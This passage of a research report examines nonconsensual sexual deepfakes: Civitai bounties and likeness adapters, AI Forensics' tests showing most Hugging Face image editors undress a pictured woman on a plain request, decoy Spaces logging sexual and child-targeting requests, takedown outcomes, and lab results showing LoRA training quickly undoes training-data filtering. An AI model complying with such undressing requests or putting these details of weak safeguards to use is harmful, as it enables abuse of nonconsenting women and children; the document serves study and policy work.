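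Four bounties raised the question of consent directly. In three, the requesters claimed to want a deepfake of themselves. In the fourth, other users, who had no moderation powers, questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Nobody could check any of these claims, and the site had no procedure for the woman to confirm or deny what the requester said about her.

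### The warning notice and the August 2024 rule

Civitai put a notice on some bounties that asked for a real person's likeness. The notice limited users to work-safe pictures and non-commercial use, and gave the person depicted or their lawyer a way to request removal. It appeared on 85.6% of deepfake bounties with mild pictures but only 58.3% of the explicit ones.

The second percentage comes from just 24 bounties, 14 with the notice and 10 without. At the mild group's rate, 20 or 21 would have had it. Chance alone would probably not produce a gap this large, but the sample is much too small to estimate the true rate precisely. Civitai hasn't published how it decides where the notice appears. If it relied on requesters to declare that a real person was involved, the gap would be easy to explain, because people openly asking for forbidden pictures have the most reason not to declare it.

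The notice was a weak measure in any case, because it reminded people of a rule on pages where some of them were already breaking it.

Between 17 and 22 August 2024, Civitai changed its terms to prohibit all bounties for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues report that both mild and explicit bounties of this kind were still on the site when they wrote their paper, by which time Civitai had extended the ban to everything it hosted. They don't give separate counts for the months before and after August 2024, so the rule may have reduced new requests without ending them. Some of the remaining pages may also have been old bounties that had closed long before. Leaving those up would be a smaller failure than accepting new ones, and easier to fix, since Civitai had already marked most of those pages with its own notice.

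### One photograph instead of a LoRA

An image editor needs only one picture of a person, whereas Hawkins and colleagues found that a likeness LoRA needs about twenty or more. The user uploads a photograph and types the change they want, and the model redraws what the instruction concerns while keeping the face, pose and background.

This matters most for people who aren't famous. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the change to 2023, when general-purpose models let anyone with an internet connection and a single photo target any woman. Someone may have only one profile picture of a colleague or classmate, which would be too little to train a good LoRA but is enough for an editor.

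Likeness adapters still have some advantages for an abuser. A LoRA can show a face from angles and in settings that no single photograph contains, and its users don't need any pictures of the woman. Somebody who wants a long series of images of one actress may well prefer a LoRA, but there is little reason to use one for a single fake nude of a neighbour.

The neighbour's photograph never appears in a hub's catalogue, so AI Forensics tested the tools themselves.

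### Three tests of Hugging Face Spaces

Hugging Face had about 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, and many are free to use. A search for those with an NSFW tag turned up working undressing tools that ran on the company's own hardware. Bouchaud and Semenzin also found posts on the site comparing such tools on price and on how well they preserved the victim's face, which they describe as in effect a shopping guide.

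Their best-known results are 3%, seven out of nine, and 73%. These come from separate tests on separate samples.

#### Reading the code

On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to a hundred for each. They used a language model, GLM-5.2, to look for moderation in the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or video. About 15 of these (3%) showed any sign of checking the finished picture, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph.

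The few Spaces with a check mostly used the filter that originally came with Stable Diffusion. If it finds explicit content, the visitor gets a message suggesting another idea instead of the picture. Visitors to a Space can't switch the filter off, as people running the model at home can. It is free and takes only a few lines of code to add, so neither price nor effort explains why so few Spaces had a check.

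A code review covers only what the Space's author wrote, so it would miss a model that its developer had trained to refuse, or an outside service that screened requests before answering them. Some of the Spaces may also have had little ability to produce nudity in the first place. The researchers acknowledge that a language model reading hundreds of programs will make some mistakes.

#### Asking nine image editors

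The second test examined whether popular image-editing models could undress a person in a picture. The researchers identified the nine models behind the top Spaces in Hugging Face's image-editing category, sorted by the default ranking. They gave each model the same picture of a woman and the same short, plain instruction to undress her. The woman was AI-generated, so the test harmed no real person. Seven of the nine models produced the requested edit.

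Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that mainstream services such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. People who test safeguards usually have to reword a request or hide its purpose, but the researchers made no attempt to disguise what they wanted, and the hosted tools had hardly any safeguards to get around.

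The sample of nine is small, and it came from the default ranking, which sorts Spaces by what Hugging Face calls relevance. That is not quite the same as popularity, although some news reports described the nine as the most used. The seven models that complied have no effective safeguard against undressing a stranger, since a plain request was enough. The test is much weaker evidence about the other two, which refused a single plain request but might comply with a different wording.

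#### The decoy Spaces

Neither of these tests could show what visitors wanted, and no collection of real prompts from Hugging Face existed. The researchers therefore published image-editing Spaces that looked functional but had no working editor. A visitor could upload a picture and type an instruction. The Space logged the request and returned a generic error message, and it never generated an image or video.

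Over one week the Spaces collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. The researchers used Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that reads text and images, to sort the requests, and checked a subset by hand. The model classed 73% as sexual. The rest were ordinary jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph.

In 83% of the sexual requests, users sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. These roughly 655 requests made up 61% of all requests the Spaces received. Women were the target in 95% of them.

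Only 3.6% of all requests, about 39, concerned recognisable people. A model can't recognise every minor influencer, so the true share of requests for people with some public profile is probably higher. But film stars and politicians would have been easy to spot, and they were rare.

Bouchaud and Semenzin don't know how many of the other people were real. Some of the pictures may have been AI-generated, and some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves or of a consenting partner. The 83% is therefore an upper limit on the share of sexual requests that would have produced NCII of the person in the picture. The true share is unknown, but it would be small only if these exceptions were very common.

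#### The figures for minors

The researchers found that 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Some users uploaded a picture of a clothed girl, and at least one described a young child. If the Spaces had worked, they would have produced AI-generated CSAM.

The 6.7% is a share of sexual requests only. Since 73% of the 1,081 requests were sexual, it equals 4.9% of all requests (0.73 × 6.7%), or about 53. If someone quotes a figure of up to 4.5% of all queries for this test, the different denominator explains most of the gap from 6.7%, but not all of it, because 4.5% would be at most 49 requests.

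The count is less certain than either percentage suggests. Gemma had to judge age from a picture or a few words, which makes it hard to tell 17 from 19. In a group this small, a dozen errors would noticeably change the result, though it would still be true that people sent such requests to an ordinary-looking photo editor within a week of its launch.

### How far the decoy result generalises

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound on the explicit content that such Spaces process, because they had not advertised theirs as sexual tools. That is reasonable for Spaces advertised as sexual tools, but less convincing for image-editing Spaces as a whole.

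People who want to remove a background have little reason to try an unknown Space when the big commercial services and many other good tools can do it, but people whose requests those services have refused have to keep looking. New and obscure Spaces may therefore attract an unusually large share of sexual requests, in which case 73% would overstate the share on popular Spaces.

The error message could have had a similar effect. The researchers removed duplicates, but a user who got the error and reworded the request would presumably have added a second entry. People with a sexual request might have been more likely to retry, especially if they mistook the error for a filter. To protect users' privacy, the Spaces recorded no accounts or addresses, so the 1,081 requests could have come from a thousand people or from two hundred.

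The result is best read as describing the requests that a few new, unbranded image editors received in one week. Even if the share of sexual requests on popular Spaces were half as large, it would still be more than a third, and the code review suggests that almost none of those Spaces would have checked requests.

The two studies can't be compared directly, since they differ in date, site and tool, but the contrast between them is still informative.

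| | Civitai bounties | Decoy Spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2023 to January 2025 | One week, published July 2026 |
| Requests | 4,847 | 1,081 |
| Who could read a request | Any visitor to the site | Only the operator of the Space |
| What users mostly wanted | A LoRA | An edited picture |
| Sexual or otherwise mature | 48% | 73% |
| Women among the people targeted | 89% of deepfake requests | 95% of requests to sexualise someone |
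| Who the people were | Mostly actors and other public figures | 3.6% of requests concerned recognisable people |

On the bounty board, people posted requests under a username and mostly attached pictures of clothed performers. In the decoy Spaces, where requests seemed to go to a machine, users mostly asked for sexual pictures of people nobody would recognise. Privacy surely explains part of the difference, and so does the type of tool. Paying for a LoRA makes more sense when many people want to see the person it depicts, while a free editor that needs only one photo makes sense for anyone.

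Because of this difference, a rule against likeness adapters mainly protects women like those in the bounties, while the women in the decoy requests need safeguards on whatever server runs the editor.

### The ethics of decoys

The researchers deceived their users, who thought they were using a real tool and had not agreed to take part in a study. Covert research needs a strong reason. Their reason was that no other source of real prompts existed outside the company, and that people who knew they were being watched would have typed different things.

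The researchers also took steps to limit the harm. Their Spaces didn't promote sexual use and carried a notice telling users not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to. The researchers stored only what users submitted. Before publishing, they shared their findings with Hugging Face and incorporated some of the company's feedback into the report. It would be unfair to call the experiment entrapment, since the visitors brought their own photographs and ideas.

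The women in the photographs are a harder problem, because they had not agreed to anything either, and the researchers received their pictures along with descriptions of what users wanted done to them. A decoy that accepts uploads may also receive actual abuse imagery, which researchers in many countries may not lawfully keep. Because the Spaces recorded nothing about their users, the researchers had no account or address to give the police, even for the roughly 53 requests that targeted minors. Collecting more would have allowed some reports, but it would also have given a research group the personal details of hundreds of people, many of whom had only wanted to restore a picture. Collecting so little data seems right for a first study of one week, but it would be harder to defend in a decoy that ran for months.

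Ghosh and colleagues faced a similar problem, even though their material was public. They sent the URLs of bounty images to OpenAI for labelling, and some of those images may have shown real people who had not consented. OpenAI's terms at the time barred it from training on such data but allowed it to keep the data for up to 30 days. The team calls this a residual concern and suggests that later studies use models researchers can run on their own machines. Open-weight models such as Gemma can be run this way.

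The decoy experiment measured what people tried to make. Because no one received a picture, it also can't show how many users would have kept one, shared it or sent it to the victim. The seven compliant editors suggest that many of these users would have succeeded elsewhere on the site.

### Hugging Face's reply

Hugging Face's position is known mainly from what it told WIRED. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan summarised those statements in a letter to Clément Delangue, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress released. The company acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

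The technical argument has some merit. A Space runs whatever code its author wrote. Civitai's generator receives every prompt in the same form, so Civitai can check them all in one place. A Space, however, may take its instructions from a text box, a menu, a drawing or a file, and may pass them to a model on another company's server. A filter that had to interpret every such program would often fail, and authors could evade it by disguising what their programs do.

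The same fact also counts against the company, which lets strangers run their own programs on its hardware and under its name, often for free. Almost none of the popular image generators among these programs have a filter. One AI Forensics researcher argued that lacking "the means or will to moderate" such tools should not excuse the company from responsibility for predictable results.

The reply also addresses a broader demand than the evidence requires. The problem that AI Forensics documented is concentrated in image editors, which Hugging Face already lists as a separate category. The company could require a standard filter in any editor that runs on free hardware or appears in search results, and provide the code. It could also test each popular editor as the researchers did, with an artificial picture and a plain instruction. On 5 August Bouchaud and Semenzin announced a prototype that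 automates such a test. These measures would deal with the seven editors that carried out the researchers' instruction on the first attempt, but they would not stop a determined author who hid an undressing tool behind an innocent page.

Users have raised the same risk on Hugging Face's own forum. A post titled *Urgent Community Concern* warned that users could make explicit pictures from innocent people's photos in Spaces, and that the site had no strict restrictions to prevent it.

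### Questions from Washington, Paris and Brussels

Hassan sent her letter on 30 July 2026, two days after the AI Forensics report came out, and asked for answers by 20 August. She was the committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, so the company could decline to answer.

Her questions addressed the weak points in the company's reply. She asked what review a Space had to pass before it went public and how the company handled prompts that broke its rules. If the company believed that platform-wide filtering was impossible, she wanted to know whether it had ever tried and what exactly had prevented it. She asked which duties fell to Hugging Face, the operator of a Space, the model's developer and any outside service. She also asked how people could report that someone had used a hosted tool to make intimate images of them.

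Two of the questions were how many Spaces and other tools the company had identified as capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. Outsiders can't work out either figure from the public catalogue, and without these figures they can't tell whether the promised work on the "gap" has achieved much.

Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that Sarah El Haïry, the French High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, to the media regulator Arcom, and to Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal material online. A referral is a request to look into something and doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

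Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the Commission said it was examining the findings. The Commission pointed to the Digital Services Act and to parts of the AI Act due to take effect on 2 August. The EU's ban on nudification systems was then still four months away.

As of early December 2026, Hugging Face does not seem to have published a response to Hassan's letter or a count of the Spaces it removed. None of the three bodies that received the French referral appears to have announced a result.

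## What happened when hubs removed files

Without a count of the Spaces that Hugging Face removed, the best evidence on what removals achieve comes from 2025. That year, Civitai banned adapters of real people and deleted tens of thousands of them, and Tensor.Art restricted such files seven weeks later. This was a rough natural experiment with publicly visible results. The effects of the removals are hard to isolate, though, because a new federal law and the closure of the best-known deepfake site came the same spring, and no comparable hub kept its files.

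### April to July 2025

Civitai's first restrictions came on 23 April. 404 Media reported that they left likeness adapters online but ended payments to their creators and made the files harder to find. Some creators started leaving at once. A guide to copying models to Tensor.Art, *Importing your models to Tensor Art via Wizard* (2025), appeared on Civitai the next day, and its author wrote that everyone was announcing the same move. The author complained about hidden LoRAs and new limits on images of real people. The author also thought it unwise to depend on one unprofitable site that was often offline, a concern that creators who had never made a likeness adapter could share.

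People were also copying files in bulk. Wang and colleagues surveyed eight hubs and found a spike in models dated April 2025. About 62% of that month's models were on an archive site, and nearly four-fifths of those had arrived from Civitai on 24 April. The team describes this as a sudden migration and suggests that the new policy influenced developers. But the archive consists entirely of copies from other hubs, so one person running a bulk import could have produced the whole spike, even if no developer chose to move. Either way, copying was under way four weeks before Civitai banned likenesses.

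Civitai then lost its card payments. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) gave users three days to stock up on Buzz or buy an annual membership, but the card processor left a day early, on 22 May. Civitai announced the ban on depicting real people the same day.

Many users and creators moved from Civitai to Tensor.Art, according to 404 Media, and an import feature made it easy to bring models over. On 11 July Tensor.Art announced that it would restrict pornography and celebrity content within 72 hours. It also switched off the import feature, which it said had drawn it into Civitai's controversy over real people. The influx had evidently given Tensor.Art the same payment problem that had set off the move from Civitai.

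Nobody seems to have counted how many likeness adapters moved from Civitai to Tensor.Art. In May 2026 Wang and colleagues found 297 models on Tensor.Art labeled as coming from Civitai, but very few models in their survey reproduced real people. They also compared the hubs' written policies, and listed a restriction at Tensor.Art on real people's likenesses but none on sexual content. Tensor.Art had called its restrictions on both temporary, and it appears to have kept only the one on likenesses.

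### What payment companies, laws and the press each caused

There is a strong case that payment companies were the main cause of the removal, because their talks with Civitai explain why it had to finish within a week. Two days before announcing the ban, Civitai said that the April restrictions had not satisfied its old payment processor, but that reversing them would end any chance of finding a new one.

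Payment companies may have worried more about mature content than about likenesses. Civitai attributed the loss of its processor to mature content uploaded by users, and it continued to allow that content after May. It still had no replacement processor in July. Card payments returned in October, but only on the site without mature content, which Civitai (2025) relaunched as a separate platform. The likeness ban therefore seems to have been a condition for negotiating, but it did not by itself restore card payments on the original site.

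The legal explanation is weaker. Civitai cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed three days before the ban. But the American law covers published images, its removal requirement would not take effect for another year, and the EU had not yet proposed a ban on nudification systems. No law that Civitai named required it to delete a LoRA with clothed previews. The new laws could still have mattered by making payment companies more nervous. Tensor.Art mentioned card organisations and regulators together when it explained its own restrictions, and outsiders can't separate the effects of legal pressure from those of payment pressure.

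404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* credits the ban partly to the outlet's own reporting. There was a precedent in 2023, when 404 Media reported that Civitai had begun blocking prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms the same day the outlet published an investigation of the site. The episode also showed how quickly such pressure can fade. After its computing supplier started filtering sexual images, Civitai told users that it had found a possible replacement and that the old service might be back the next day. The pressure of 2025 had a lasting effect, probably because a site with pornography cannot replace its card processor as easily as its computing supplier.

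Press coverage had its clearest effect at Hugging Face, where there was no sign of a payment dispute, but that effect was much smaller.

### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai users began organising an archive on Discord in early May 2025, before the ban, and worked faster once Civitai announced it. By July the group had hundreds of members, and some were sharing software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models there.

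A moderator would have learned very little from most of these files, which had names such as "Test model" and pages that did not mention the women depicted. Users found them through an index on a separate website. 404 Media's reporter used the same index, together with a list of deleted models that Wagner and Cetinić had compiled for their study of Civitai. The list included a hash for each file, so Hugging Face could have searched for exact copies without guessing from the names.

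Journalists at Transformer easily found and examined the material a week later. Some uploaders kept adapters with explicit file names in folders of pornographic models. A few accounts had uploaded much of the collection, and one mentioned the archive project in its profile. The journalists sent Hugging Face every link they had reviewed. By 24 July the company had removed some of the files but left others, including a video adapter of an actress with a description that referred to a film she made at 15. It had not banned any of the busiest uploaders, and a brief further search turned up many more adapters from the same accounts.

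Hugging Face's head of communications had told Transformer that the company's team was always looking for content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report it. Inviting reports puts the work on whoever finds the files. In this case, the company acted on part of a list journalists had prepared for it and apparently did not check what else the same accounts had posted.

At least one adapter Transformer found was not there because of the ban. It was for sexual images of the same actress and had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so it was uploaded around the end of February, well before Civitai changed its rules. Still, most of the 5,000 must have been new to the site, because Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 likeness models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. Their search left out little-used files, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

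Hugging Face was still storing files for the archive a year later. Wang and colleagues followed the download links on 2,099 of the archive's pages and found 3,820 different files on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories had a blank description or none, and only 12% had the site's label for adult material. Few of these files were likeness adapters, but the arrangement would work the same way for any kind. Because the archive is mostly an index, Hugging Face has more influence than it might appear to have. A small team could review the 424 accounts by hand, though it would have to look for duplicates, since two of the repositories contained the same 9,982 files.

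### Fifteen per cent of what

The 5,000 files equal about 15% of the 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. 404 Media, citing data from Wagner and Cetinić, reported that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban, and 5,000 is at most 10% of that total. Growth could explain most of the difference between the two totals. Uploaders were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month in December 2024, and five more months at that rate would bring the count to about 46,000.

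Neither percentage is a survival rate, because the three counts cover different sets of files. The 34,439 files had a "Celebrity" tag in December 2024, the 50,000 were deleted after May 2025, and the 5,000 were those one reporter could find on one host in July, while people were still uploading. Some of the re-uploaded files may never have had the tag, and others may have been newer than the December count. The reporter also could not see copies on other sites or private computers, so the true share that survived was higher than 10%.

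The share of files that archivists copied is also a poor measure of how much people had used them. If the archivists started with their favourites, 5,000 files could include most of the adapters that people had been downloading, but if they copied whatever came first, the files might account for a tenth of earlier downloads or less.

### What would show that a removal worked

Whether a removal succeeded could depend on the measure, since fewer copies might remain while everyone who wanted one still found it. Apart from the press reports, most of the evidence comes from the survey by Wang and colleagues and two other studies from 2026. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) analysed the models and images that people shared on a 4chan board, and *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked activity on three sites.

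| Measure | What success would look like | Who has measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Files still reachable | Fewer working copies on any site | 404 Media, Wang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues, each in part |
| Downloads | Fewer downloads across all copies | Nobody |
| Search effort | Ordinary users fail to find a file, or give up | Transformer, informally |
| New uploads | Fewer new likeness adapters across all sites | Nobody, except for fragments |
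| Images in circulation | Fewer new fakes of real people | Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, by counting posts |
| Reports by victims | Fewer complaints and requests for help | Nobody |

Wang and colleagues found that 997 models, or 12% of the harmful models they identified on the archive, were still available there after disappearing from Civitai. The 12% is the share of those harmful models that had been banned elsewhere, not the share of banned files that survived. The other harmful models on the archive were still on their original sites or had at least not been removed by a moderator.

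Cui and colleagues report a much higher figure. They collected links posted on 4chan's Adult Requests board in early 2026 and kept 1,451 that led to sexual models. Nearly all the links went through a single archive, and the original host or uploader had deleted 63% of those models at least once. This shows how heavily this group of users relied on archived copies. But the team counted only links that still worked, which excluded files that had vanished for good, so the 63% can't be used to estimate how often deletion succeeds.

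Wang and colleagues found that the number of new harmful models on Civitai fell only from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. Most were sexual or copied protected characters, which the May ban didn't cover, so the number would have stayed level even if Civitai had caught every likeness adapter. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for words common in descriptions of abusive models. That count may include models unrelated to abuse, because one of the words was "realistic", which many landscape and portrait models also use.

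*It Takes a Forum* reports one new celebrity LoRA a day on 4chan, compared with Civitai's earlier rate of nearly eighty. The gap is indirect evidence that creators were making fewer of them. They may have continued at the old rate somewhere researchers have not looked, but an adapter has a small audience if outsiders can't find it.

### Three sites after the law and the closure

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied finished images and requests for them, not adapters. They treated two events as a single shock. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and a week later MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off. By November 2023 the site had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

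If the shock had frightened people off, activity should have fallen on other sites too. The researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan's Adult Requests board and in the relevant sections of two large pornographic sites. They call the two sites Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for synthetic sexual images of real people. The posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

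A simple before-and-after count would be misleading, because whole sites grow and shrink. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for each deepfake section out of other pornographic sections on the same site:

gap(t) = Y(t) − [w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + … + wₙXₙ(t)]

Here Y(t) is the number of posts in the deepfake section in week t, and each X(t) is the number in one of the comparison sections. The weights w are zero or positive and add up to one. The software chooses them to keep the gap as close to zero as possible before 28 April, and any gap afterwards is the estimated effect.

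To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the shock had hit it. They then ranked all the sections by how much worse the stand-in fitted after 28 April than before. A deepfake section that ranks first of 27 has a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

| Section | Average gap, posts a week | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
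| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The gap was about half of the section's average weekly posts on Website A and about a third on 4chan. Website A also gained about 111 more new contributors a week than its stand-in. The only negative gap was in Website B's "Celebrities" section. It could easily be due to chance, or users may have stopped choosing that label.

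The 4chan figure ranks as high as the test allows, but with only nine comparison boards the p-value can't go below 0.1. The whole site had also been offline from 14 to 25 April. On Website A, the rise started in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law, or that the UK's Online Safety Act, which had a deadline on 16 March, may have played a part. When they moved the start of the shock to that date, the average gap stayed about the same, at 763 posts.

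These results make it very unlikely that the shock greatly reduced activity on the three sites in the five months after it. The researchers also conclude that activity moved from one site to another, but the results are weaker evidence for that. The study did not follow any users from MrDeepFakes to the other sites. Better tools could have increased posts in the deepfake sections without affecting the comparison sections. Civitai's ban also fell within the period and could have raised or lowered the numbers.

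The study also can't show whether total activity rose, because it doesn't measure how much activity ended with MrDeepFakes. The researchers argue that the ecosystem grew overall because each of the three sites had more activity in the study year than MrDeepFakes had in its seven years, but that comparison only shows how big the sites were.

The study's timing also limits what it can show about the law. Platforms did not yet have to remove images under it, and the researchers saw no sign of removals on any of the sites, so they were mostly observing how people reacted to news of the law.

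A law may have more effect once it has been in force for some time. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) describes a search for legislators' names on deepfake sites. Legislators from countries with explicit laws against this abuse were less likely to appear. The search found only dozens of names, and countries that pass such laws early may differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

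### Copies without a host and images made in private

A removal request works when a company has the file and can delete it. In peer-to-peer sharing, people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, and the file remains available as long as someone keeps sharing it. Adapters suit this method because they are small. At 62 megabytes each, 5,000 adapters take up 310 gigabytes, and all 34,439 celebrity models would take up about 2.1 terabytes, which fits on one external hard drive.

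Researchers can see people discussing and exchanging copies, though they can't count those on private drives. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 4chan and Reddit posts as *It Takes a Forum*. The 4chan users mentioned LoRAs more than any other tool. They shared files through temporary hosting services and private message groups, and some long-standing members said they kept their more extreme images for private groups because they thought the law did not cover such groups.

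Mentions of such tools and services rose briefly in July and August 2025, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's ban may have displaced sharing to 4chan. Their data start on 9 June, after the ban, so they have no earlier baseline for the rise. The rise also coincided with Tensor.Art's restrictions and the publicity about Hugging Face, either of which could have led people to look for files.

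The Adult Requests board itself closed in May 2026. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, published that September, describes growing interest on 4chan's Technology board in making such images at home. The analysts found more than 36,000 posts mentioning AI image tools between 20 May and 8 September, with a peak in early August. Many of these posts were harmless, and this count also starts after the closure that supposedly caused the increase.

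Private image-making makes it harder to judge whether a stricter law has worked. If the law leads a man to keep a fake picture of a woman to himself, nobody else sees it, but he has still made it without her consent. The number of posted images would fall, even though more people might be asking for instructions.

### Whether harder access deters anyone

According to the argument that removal is futile, anyone who wants a banned adapter can find a copy in an archive, so the hub has only inconvenienced its users and can no longer see what they do. Cui and colleagues come close to this view when they advise hubs to focus on preventing publication instead of deleting files afterwards. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that MrDeepFakes opened about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, and that when a 2018 American law led two large sex-advertising sites to close, advertising on foreign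 sites grew within months.

Most people do not collect adapters, so removing them from Civitai should still reduce their use. Before the ban, someone could type an actress's name on the site, look at the previews and often run the adapter there for a few cents. Afterwards, the same person had to learn that an archive existed, find the file in it, and have the hardware and patience to run it. Each extra step should deter some people. Research on bans partly supports this, since Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite studies in which banning communities reduced abuse on the site that banned them.

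No one has measured how many people gave up looking for likeness adapters, but the 4chan data suggest that people who couldn't make images themselves had little luck asking strangers in public. Medeiros and colleagues found 17,702 posts asking someone else to make an image, and only 62 of them (0.4%) received one in reply. The real rate was probably higher, because the software could miss replies that didn't link back to the request.

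Harder access evidently doesn't stop people who are willing to spend a few evenings learning how to make images. Of 172 named users who posted images, 71 had started out in another role, mostly just chatting, and 40 of those 71 had previously exchanged posts with someone who gave technical advice.

Casual users also depend on commercial decisions that can change quickly. Until October 2025, one nudification app dominated the promotional posts that Medeiros and colleagues collected from Reddit. That month, its operator reserved the right to cancel the credits it gave people for referrals. Although the operator had not banned anything, mentions of the app fell sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints about lost credits.

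The weak point in the argument for deterrence is that a casual user who can no longer find an adapter can use one of the hosted image editors that Stan wrote about, which is easier than finding an archived LoRA and doesn't require a graphics card. Removing likeness adapters could therefore greatly reduce their use but have little effect on the number of fakes.

How much removing files helps depends on who the target is. Among the AI-generated sexual images that Cui and colleagues traced, Stable Diffusion XL accounted for 36% of those showing celebrities and 18% of those showing other people. The team attributes the difference to the supply of adapters made for particular celebrities. Actresses and influencers are therefore most likely to benefit when these adapters become harder to get, but archivists are also most eager to save the adapters that depict them.

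Few people will set out to preserve an adapter that generates images of a private woman, but people who copy thousands of files in bulk may take it along with the rest unless the hub deletes it first.

Surviving copies show that a determined person can still get the files, but not how many people do, so they don't prove that removal is futile. Download figures would come closest to settling the question. Civitai's celebrity models averaged about 570,000 downloads a month between November 2022 and December 2024. Hugging Face could add up the monthly downloads of the archived copies and compare the total with that figure. If the copies attract a few thousand downloads a month, the ban greatly reduced the use of these adapters. If they attract hundreds of thousands, it mostly changed where people get them.

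## Laboratory tests of whether base-model safety survives adapters

An adapter works only when attached to a base model, so the base model's developer may be able to limit abuse that takedowns on the hubs can't prevent. The developer can keep unwanted content out of the training data, suppress the model's ability to produce it after training, train the model to resist learning it, or add a filter that checks prompts and images. Researchers have tested how much of this protection remains after further training.

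The protections should fail in different ways. If a model has never seen something, a user has to teach it from new pictures. If the developer suppressed something the model had learned, most of the knowledge is probably still in the weights, so a little training should bring it back, perhaps even training on something unrelated. A filter is a separate program that keeps working until the user removes it.

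### Output filters

*HOSE* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, describes the usual filters as rejecting suspicious prompts or blacking out explicit pictures. Attaching a LoRA doesn't weaken these filters, so a picture generated on a hub's own server goes through the same check whether it was made with five adapters or none.

But filters make mistakes. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compared two common detectors, used together, with three people's judgements of 250 images. For nudity, the detectors missed 10% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe ones. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that one of the two, NudeNet, often flags images that are censored or not explicit. A server filter this accurate would still catch most abuse, but the errors also affect the other evidence, because researchers often use the same detectors to decide whether nudity has returned to a model.

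### Filtering the training data

Even after illegal pictures are removed from its training set, a model can still produce sexual images of children by combining what it learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Thorn and other child-safety groups therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any training set that contains adult sexual material, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations.

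Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested that advice with a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. They filtered out pictures of children but kept other pictures with glasses, just as a developer following the advice would keep adult material. Using the design of the first Stable Diffusion models, they then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public collections, one of 2.3 million pictures and the other of 34 million pictures with faces.

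The filter removed more than a quarter of each collection, although only about 7% of the pictures in the smaller one and 12% in the larger showed children. It still left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger.

The team measured difficulty by the number of pictures a user would have to generate. If each picture succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n pictures is

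1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

and the team reported the smallest n that brings this to 95%. For the filtered models it was 12 and 9, which means that roughly a quarter of the pictures succeeded without any further training. After 16 minutes of LoRA training on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered model from the smaller collection needed one more picture than its unfiltered twin. The model from the larger collection needed no more than its twin.

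The filter did have a lasting effect on apparent age. On average, raters judged the children in pictures from the unfiltered models to be about seven and a half, and those from the filtered models about fifteen. After the LoRA training, the average was ten to eleven.

Creţu and colleagues also simulated a perfect filter, since one that missed thousands of pictures might be expected to fail. They used Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character from November 2022, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't have learned about because its developers had finished training it by then. Neither the character's name nor twenty written descriptions produced it. After LoRA training on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 generated images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

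The team concludes from these results that filtering gives open-weight models no protection. They propose that an effective safeguard should make successful adaptation require about as many resources as training a new model. Training Stable Diffusion took tens of thousands of graphics-processor hours, so filtering clearly fails this standard when adaptation takes 16 minutes on one processor.

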